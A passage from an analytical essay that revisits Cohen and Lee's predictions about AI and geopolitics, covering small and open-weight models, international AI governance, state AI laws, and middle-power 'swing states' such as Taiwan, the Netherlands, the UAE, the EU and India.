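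Small models have become useful at the same time. In November 2026 Meta released Muse Ember, its smallest model. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) says it is meant for work that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) "repeat all day", such as extracting information and parsing long documents. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that Ember scores 36 on an index of general capability at $0.14 per task, while the larger Muse Wonder scores 44 at $6.95. A business with millions of routine tasks will often care more about cutting the cost to a fiftieth than about losing eight points.

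This supports the first of Cohen and Lee's reasons for expecting smaller models, but not their picture of many specialised models from many developers. Ember is a small general model from one of the world's largest technology companies, which has not published the weights. It also has much less factual knowledge than its rivals, answering 21.1% of questions correctly in one test and declining to answer 64%.

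Ember probably owes some of its ability to a larger model, too. According to TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026), Meta describes Ember as the first model it trained using Muse Wonder Full. If good small models generally depend on large ones in this way, a shift to smaller models will not end the market's dependence on the few companies that can afford to build large ones.

The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is built on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). That is nearly three times the reported size of GPT-4, one of Cohen and Lee's examples of a large closed model. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has. Anyone may download the model, but most users will have to rent it from a company with a data centre.

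Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. They ask whether models will become a commodity, which Cohen and Lee thought possible if small models kept improving. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index in October, three points behind the best closed model, at half the price. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), so customers who want the best model still have to pay for a closed one. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, but its revenue rose by more than $5 billion.

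The rapid improvement of closed models is evidence against an early plateau. K3.1 Pro also suggests a way to keep improving models despite the shortage of text. Moonshot improved it mainly with more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. This takes a lot of computing power but doesn't require a larger model or much new text from the web. Progress can therefore continue to favour companies with many chips even if models stop growing.

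For regulators, a large open-weight model combines the difficulties of both futures. Few companies can build one, but once the weights are public, anyone who can rent enough chips can run it, and supervising the developer no longer prevents misuse. According to Maier, Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working cyberattacks before releasing the weights. A determined user might be able to train that ability back in.

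### International governance

Cohen and Lee thought comprehensive global rules were unrealistic, at least in the short term, because too many parties were involved, the technology was too widespread and the incentive to outdo rivals was too strong. They thought a pause in AI development was even less likely. They dated the call for a pause to 2022, probably by mistake, since the best-known appeal was published in March 2023. In that open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

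No comprehensive rules have appeared, and most specialists do not expect them soon. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* presented a survey of more than 350 experts. Over 80% of them rated how coherent AI governance would be in 2035 below 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the median rating was 29. They disagreed much more about who would be able to build the most advanced models, which had been the key debate in the essay two and a half years earlier. About 46% expected two or three actors and 54% expected dozens, with few answers near the middle.

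Cohen and Lee had more hope for groups of like-minded countries, particularly those that included both the US and Japan. They suggested that the Hiroshima Process, led by the G7 group of rich democracies, might be the most significant effort. The G7 agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, and in 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, began publishing companies' reports on how they apply it. This is a tangible result, as Cohen and Lee predicted, but the code is voluntary. They also proposed a "T-12" of technologically advanced democracies, as Cohen and Richard Fontaine had in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020. No group of that name seems to have formed.

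Broader gatherings have produced more than Cohen and Lee expected, mainly scientific assessments. In November 2023, 29 governments, including the US and China, signed a joint declaration on AI risks at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Governments have found it harder to keep agreeing on policy, and the US and the UK declined to sign the declaration from the follow-up summit in Paris in 2025.

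The essay's most successful prediction about governance concerned a scientific panel modelled on the UN's climate panel, an idea Cohen and Lee called "realistic and measured". The UN General Assembly established such a panel in August 2025. According to Minkara, the idea came from a high-level UN body, apparently the advisory group that Cohen and Lee mention only in passing. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel's 40 members published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and their first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Bengio co-chairs the panel and also leads the Bletchley report, which has an overlapping purpose.

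Cohen and Lee were right that such a panel was feasible, but the coalition behind it was not the one they favoured. The General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with China, Russia and America's European allies in favour and only the US and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Cohen and Lee had assumed that disagreement between rivals would be the main obstacle and that Washington would take part in any arrangement that worked. However, the panel only assesses evidence, and it is much easier for countries to agree to that than to binding rules.

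### Companies as rivals to governments

Segal finds the dominance of private companies more troubling, arguing that the leading AI developers have power and reach comparable in some respects to those of countries. They understand their systems better than regulators do, could set technical standards before governments act, and could cut off a weaker state's access to models during a dispute over taxes or regulation. Cohen and Lee describe companies mainly as a source of national strength and say little about what happens when a company and its own government disagree.

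Such a disagreement arose in late 2025 between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it, while American forces were using its Claude model to support operations in Iran. Segal takes the episode as proof that nobody has settled who should govern AI. It also shows a limit to comparing AI companies with states. Anthropic could refuse a customer, but the government could threaten its business with the designation, and governments can also withhold the permits and export licences that AI companies need.

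American states have used ordinary legislation. California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster. Cohen and Lee do not mention state legislatures, but the laws resemble the regulation they expected under scale up, in which governments supervise a few rich companies.

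These laws give governments more information about the companies than control over them. They will also be harder to enforce against a foreign developer whose weights are already public. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

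## Middle powers as "swing states"

Most governments have no domestic AI company comparable to Anthropic or Moonshot to regulate. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the US and China control most of the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). Cohen and Lee argue that some other countries can still shape the technology, and call these countries geopolitical swing states. The term comes from American presidential elections, where a few states that could vote for either party tend to decide the outcome.

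### Where the idea came from

In an April 2012 brief for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, Fontaine and Kliman (2012) called Turkey a global "swing state" because it was a democracy in an important location, its economy was big and still expanding, and it supported some existing international arrangements but not others. That November, Kliman and Fontaine (2012), in *Global Swing States*, urged American leaders to seek closer partnerships with four such democracies: Brazil, India, Indonesia and Turkey. The Fund later revived the term. In *Fluid Alliances in a Multipolarizing World*, De Hoop Scheffer argues that Russia's war on Ukraine has sped up the rise of regional powers and that the US and Europe need new strategies towards global swing states.

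Jared Cohen probably knew the older work, since he and Fontaine had proposed the "T-12" group of democracies together in 2020. In May 2023 Cohen, in *The rise of geopolitical swing states*, gave the term a broader meaning. His swing states are fairly stable countries with global agendas of their own and the will and means to pursue them. They need not be democracies, which lets in the Gulf monarchies, and they need not be large. He sorted them into four overlapping categories:

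- countries with an advantage in a critical part of a supply chain, such as Taiwan in advanced chips
- countries well placed to attract factories that companies are moving closer to home or to friendlier places, such as Mexico and Vietnam
- countries with a lot of capital to invest abroad, such as the Gulf states and Norway
- developed economies whose leaders have global ambitions, such as Germany and France

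Cohen expected these countries to practise "multi-alignment", choosing their partners issue by issue. His main example was India, which had moved closer to the US on defence and technology while increasing its imports from Russia by almost 400%, much of it in discounted oil. He thought the Democratic Republic of the Congo had too much conflict and corruption to profit politically from its cobalt deposits, the largest in the world. He also thought multi-alignment required the US and China to avoid all-out war, which would force other countries to think about survival. *For the world's swing countries, all geopolitics is local* (2023) discussed the paper about a week after it came out. It appeared in The National, which is based in Abu Dhabi, the capital of one of the countries the paper describes favourably.

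### Four sources of influence

In the December essay Cohen and Lee adapted the idea to AI. A swing state's influence now comes from one or more of four things:

- economic or regulatory power over how companies develop and sell technology
- distinctive AI technology and talent
- world-leading companies that control a chokepoint in the AI supply chain
- a clear national AI strategy, with the will to carry it out and capital to spend on it

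The summary of *The Generative World Order* lists eight key countries: the UK, the UAE, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and India. The report later discusses the European Union and France at length, and uses the phrase "swing states and blocs" to include the EU. The UK and Israel are included mostly for their talent. Israel, with just over nine million people, attracted $3.2 billion of private AI investment in 2022, behind only the US, China and the UK.

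Few of these eight countries could choose freely between the United States and China. Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the UK are American allies, and Taiwan can hardly side with China, which claims its territory. India and the UAE have more freedom to choose. Swing states matter in American elections because their votes are uncertain, but the Netherlands is important because it makes something no other country does, however predictable its foreign policy is. Calling it a swing state makes it easy to assume that a country with something scarce to sell can also pick its side.

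### Chips: Taiwan and the Netherlands

Taiwan dominates the production of leading-edge chips, but Cohen and Lee also write that it makes 68% of all the world's semiconductors, which can't be right. South Korean companies make most of the world's memory chips, and firms such as Intel and Texas Instruments run large factories outside Taiwan. The 68% is probably Taiwan's share of contract manufacturing, in which a company such as TSMC makes chips that other companies designed. The mistake matters little for AI, because Nvidia relies on TSMC to make the chips it designs, but it greatly exaggerates Taiwan's share of the rest of the industry.

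The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Cohen and Lee put the price of each machine at $330 million or more. That fits the newest generation, which ASML began shipping only at the end of 2023. The EUV machines then in use cost roughly half as much.

Both countries still hold these positions. According to *Non solo Cina e Usa* (Zapponini, 2026), Goldman Sachs counts them among five countries whose chipmaking abilities others would struggle to copy. It is less clear what they can do with those positions.

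Taiwanese leaders speak of a "silicon shield", meaning that the world needs the island's chips too much to let anyone attack it. Cohen and Lee cite a Council on Foreign Relations report with the opposite worry, that Beijing might attack to control TSMC. American export controls may also have weakened the shield, since China has less to lose if Taiwan stops making chips that China can't legally buy. Taiwan's American customers are also trying to depend on it less. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in the US to $165 billion. Each new factory there makes TSMC more useful to Washington, but it also makes Washington slightly less dependent on Taiwan.

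The Netherlands does not have sole control over ASML's exports. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in California, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. The American parts give the United States a legal basis for controlling where the machines go, in addition to its diplomatic influence.

A Dutch dispute over much simpler chips showed that authority over a company's headquarters can give a government little leverage when a key factory is in another country. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, which packages most of its chips, and carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

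### Capital and energy: the UAE

The United Arab Emirates had no chip industry in 2023, but Cohen and Lee describe AI investments of more than $10 billion, thousands of advanced chips bought mainly from Western countries, and the world's first minister for AI, appointed in 2017. The United States and China were both courting Emirati companies and pressing them to stop working with the other. Cohen and Lee present the UAE as a possible alternative to both powers, and suggest that its Arabic-language models might help a country of 10 million people influence billions.

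Since then the UAE has mostly sided with the United States. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the leading Emirati AI company, which had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. That November the American government authorised G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips.

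The UAE got far more than it had in 2023, but largely by giving up the option that made it a swing state. Cohen later moved some way towards this view. According to NBC Los Angeles's account of his later work on data centres, countries with money to spend on AI face a "binary" choice between the US and China, which is hard to reconcile with multi-alignment. One reason may be that China has little to offer a large buyer of computing power. Huawei produces far less of it than Nvidia, and Chinese developers want all they can get, so a threat to buy from China isn't very convincing.

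Some countries still deal with both the United States and China. Kazakhstan has attracted investment from both, but this leaves it in a "very precarious spot", according to Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026).

The Gulf's other advantage is energy. Cohen and Lee expected AI data centres to move to wherever power was plentiful, and they were right that electricity would become a constraint. Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, reports that by October 2026 Goldman Sachs was warning that the electricity grid was becoming the biggest bottleneck for American AI. Cohen had earlier suggested that the US would need an "overflow option" abroad, and named swing states as possible hosts. JPMorganChase's *Decoding the new global operating system* similarly describes Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds as using abundant energy to become key players in AI infrastructure.

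But energy is not enough to attract data centres. High-income countries have 77% of the world's data centre capacity and low-income countries less than 0.1%, according to CFi.CN's *高盛报告* (2026). Much of that capacity predates the AI boom, so the figures are weak evidence of where companies are building now. Inner Mongolia is a better example, because it has energy and a new AI data centre but not enough good chips to fill it. The Gulf states have cheap energy, money and American permission to buy chips, and few other energy-rich places have all three.

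### Rules: the European Union

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act days before the essay appeared. The law sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and regulates the rest much more lightly. It also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. Cohen and Lee thought that the EU's market of 450 million potential customers could help the rules shape AI elsewhere, and that other governments might copy parts of them. They also called the EU a leader in regulation "but not innovation". In 2022 investors funded 1.9 times as many AI companies in the US as in the EU and the UK combined.

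The EU has since had some of the influence that *The Generative World Order* predicted. Its AI Act took effect in August 2024, and the obligations for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the accompanying code of practice, but Meta refused. South Korea's own broad AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also sets special duties for high-impact uses.

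In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's requirements for most high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. It presented the delay as part of a wider effort to simplify digital rules and make European companies more competitive. The EU can set terms for foreign companies as long as they want its customers, but it also wants their technology, and its own companies have to follow the same rules.

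Cohen and Lee saw France as an exception to Europe's weakness in innovation. The French government had put €1.5 billion into AI between 2018 and 2022 and was betting on open-source companies. The best known of these, Mistral, is still much smaller than its American rivals. In 2025 the Dutch company ASML made a strategic investment of €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder. Cohen and Lee might have predicted such a link between two European strengths, since they expected swing states to form "innovation blocs", though they don't mention one between France and the Netherlands.

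### Customers: India

India's main asset is its population. Cohen and Lee also point to its research, as its share of the world's AI publications rose from 1.3% in 2010 to 5.6% in 2021. They cite Aadhaar, the government's biometric identity system, as evidence that India can build technology cheaply for more than a billion people. But they are cautious about the benefits because GDP per head was only $2,610, many Indians were not online, and Goldman's economists expected smaller productivity gains than in rich countries.

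India had also shown that it could close its market. In June 2020, two weeks after a deadly border clash, it banned 59 Chinese apps. Chinese companies lost access to hundreds of millions of users, and American companies faced fewer Chinese rivals in India.

AI companies want Indian users. In late 2025 OpenAI offered Indians a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan, and Google gave 18 months of its premium service to customers of Jio, the country's largest mobile network. In October 2025 Google also announced a $15 billion AI data centre project in the state of Andhra Pradesh. The free subscriptions suggest that companies value Indian users for their future spending and perhaps their data, but also that few would pay full price now. A market that brings in little revenue gives its government less leverage over foreign companies than its size suggests.

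### The 2026 paper

On 7 December 2026 the press covered a new Goldman Sachs paper on "AI swing states", which the bank had first shared with the news site Axios, according to Zapponini. Neither Zapponini nor CFi.CN says that the Institute wrote the paper, although it uses the Institute's vocabulary. The paper argues that no country controls the whole AI supply chain, so even the US and China need outside capital, chips, energy, talent and customers. Four groups of countries can provide these, and each group roughly matches one of the sources of influence in the 2023 report.

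| Source of influence in 2023 | Group in 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a chokepoint | Chip manufacturers | Taiwan, South Korea, Netherlands, Germany, Japan |
| National strategy and capital | Suppliers of capital, energy and infrastructure | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Australia |
| Technology and talent | Research centres | UK, France, Canada, Israel |
| Economic or regulatory power | Large markets | India, Brazil, Indonesia |

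The later list keeps all eight countries from the 2023 summary and adds eight more, all of which Cohen had already mentioned in May 2023. The large markets are the countries that Kliman and Fontaine chose in 2012, except Turkey.

The criteria have changed more than the list of countries. Regulation is no longer one of them, at least in the press accounts, and the EU is no longer listed as a bloc, although three of its members appear in other groups. Energy and infrastructure now count for more than having a national strategy. This is probably an improvement, since most people already lived in a country with an AI strategy in 2023 and a strategy is easy to write. But omitting regulation leaves out a power that the EU has used on American companies.

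PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Could Give Small Nations More Influence* (2026) emphasizes small countries, which doesn't fit well with a list that includes countries as large as India, Brazil and Indonesia. The paper says, however, that countries with neither strategic resources nor infrastructure could become "AI deserts". These countries would presumably use AI that others built and ran, on whatever terms they could get.

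According to CFi.CN, swing states have only a short window to turn the world's dependence on them into lasting influence. Cohen and Lee gave a similar warning three years earlier. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) also describes a narrow window for democracies to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. None of these accounts includes a date when the window closes or a test for whether it already has.

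### Being needed and being independent

The main objection to the swing-state idea is that a country can be indispensable without being free to act. The 2026 paper concedes that economic leverage may not bring geopolitical autonomy.

A government can use a chokepoint only if it can threaten to close it and closing it would hurt the other side more. Taiwan doesn't have this leverage over the US, which buys most of TSMC's output and is the island's most important military supporter. Even a country with a stronger position may not control everything its industry needs. ASML is based in the Netherlands, but some of its suppliers are elsewhere. Abu Dhabi will host an enormous data centre, but it will be full of chips that an American company designed and the American government licensed.

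Countries whose main asset is their market are even more exposed. The American rule of November 2026 restricts exports of advanced chips to Brazil and Indonesia, two of the paper's three large markets. Segal warns that AI companies could also cut off access themselves. Such countries may have little influence over their suppliers even if they are valuable customers.

Defenders of the idea can answer that independence is too high a standard. A country has bargaining power if it can get better terms than it otherwise would, and several swing states have done that. The UAE exchanged its Chinese ties for American chips, and India got data centres and free services. Patterson (2026) argues in *AI's Economic Winners* that even narrow points of leverage, if critical enough, helped countries shape global power over the past decade. Washington also needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation to make its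 chip controls work, and had to wait months for the Dutch.

This reply is convincing for countries with something hard to replace, but their bargaining power depends a good deal on timing. According to the 2026 paper, if financing for AI becomes scarce, countries with sovereign wealth can demand more in return for their money, but if demand for AI falls short of expectations, they may end up subsidising idle data centres.

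Economists call a similar pattern in mining and oil the obsolescing bargain. A foreign company can demand good terms before it invests, but once it has built a mine, the host government can raise taxes or even seize the mine. Data centres should give their hosts some of the same power, since a five-gigawatt campus can't be moved. But a mine can keep producing for decades under a new owner, whereas AI chips fall behind within a few years, and the host would then need Washington's permission to replace them.
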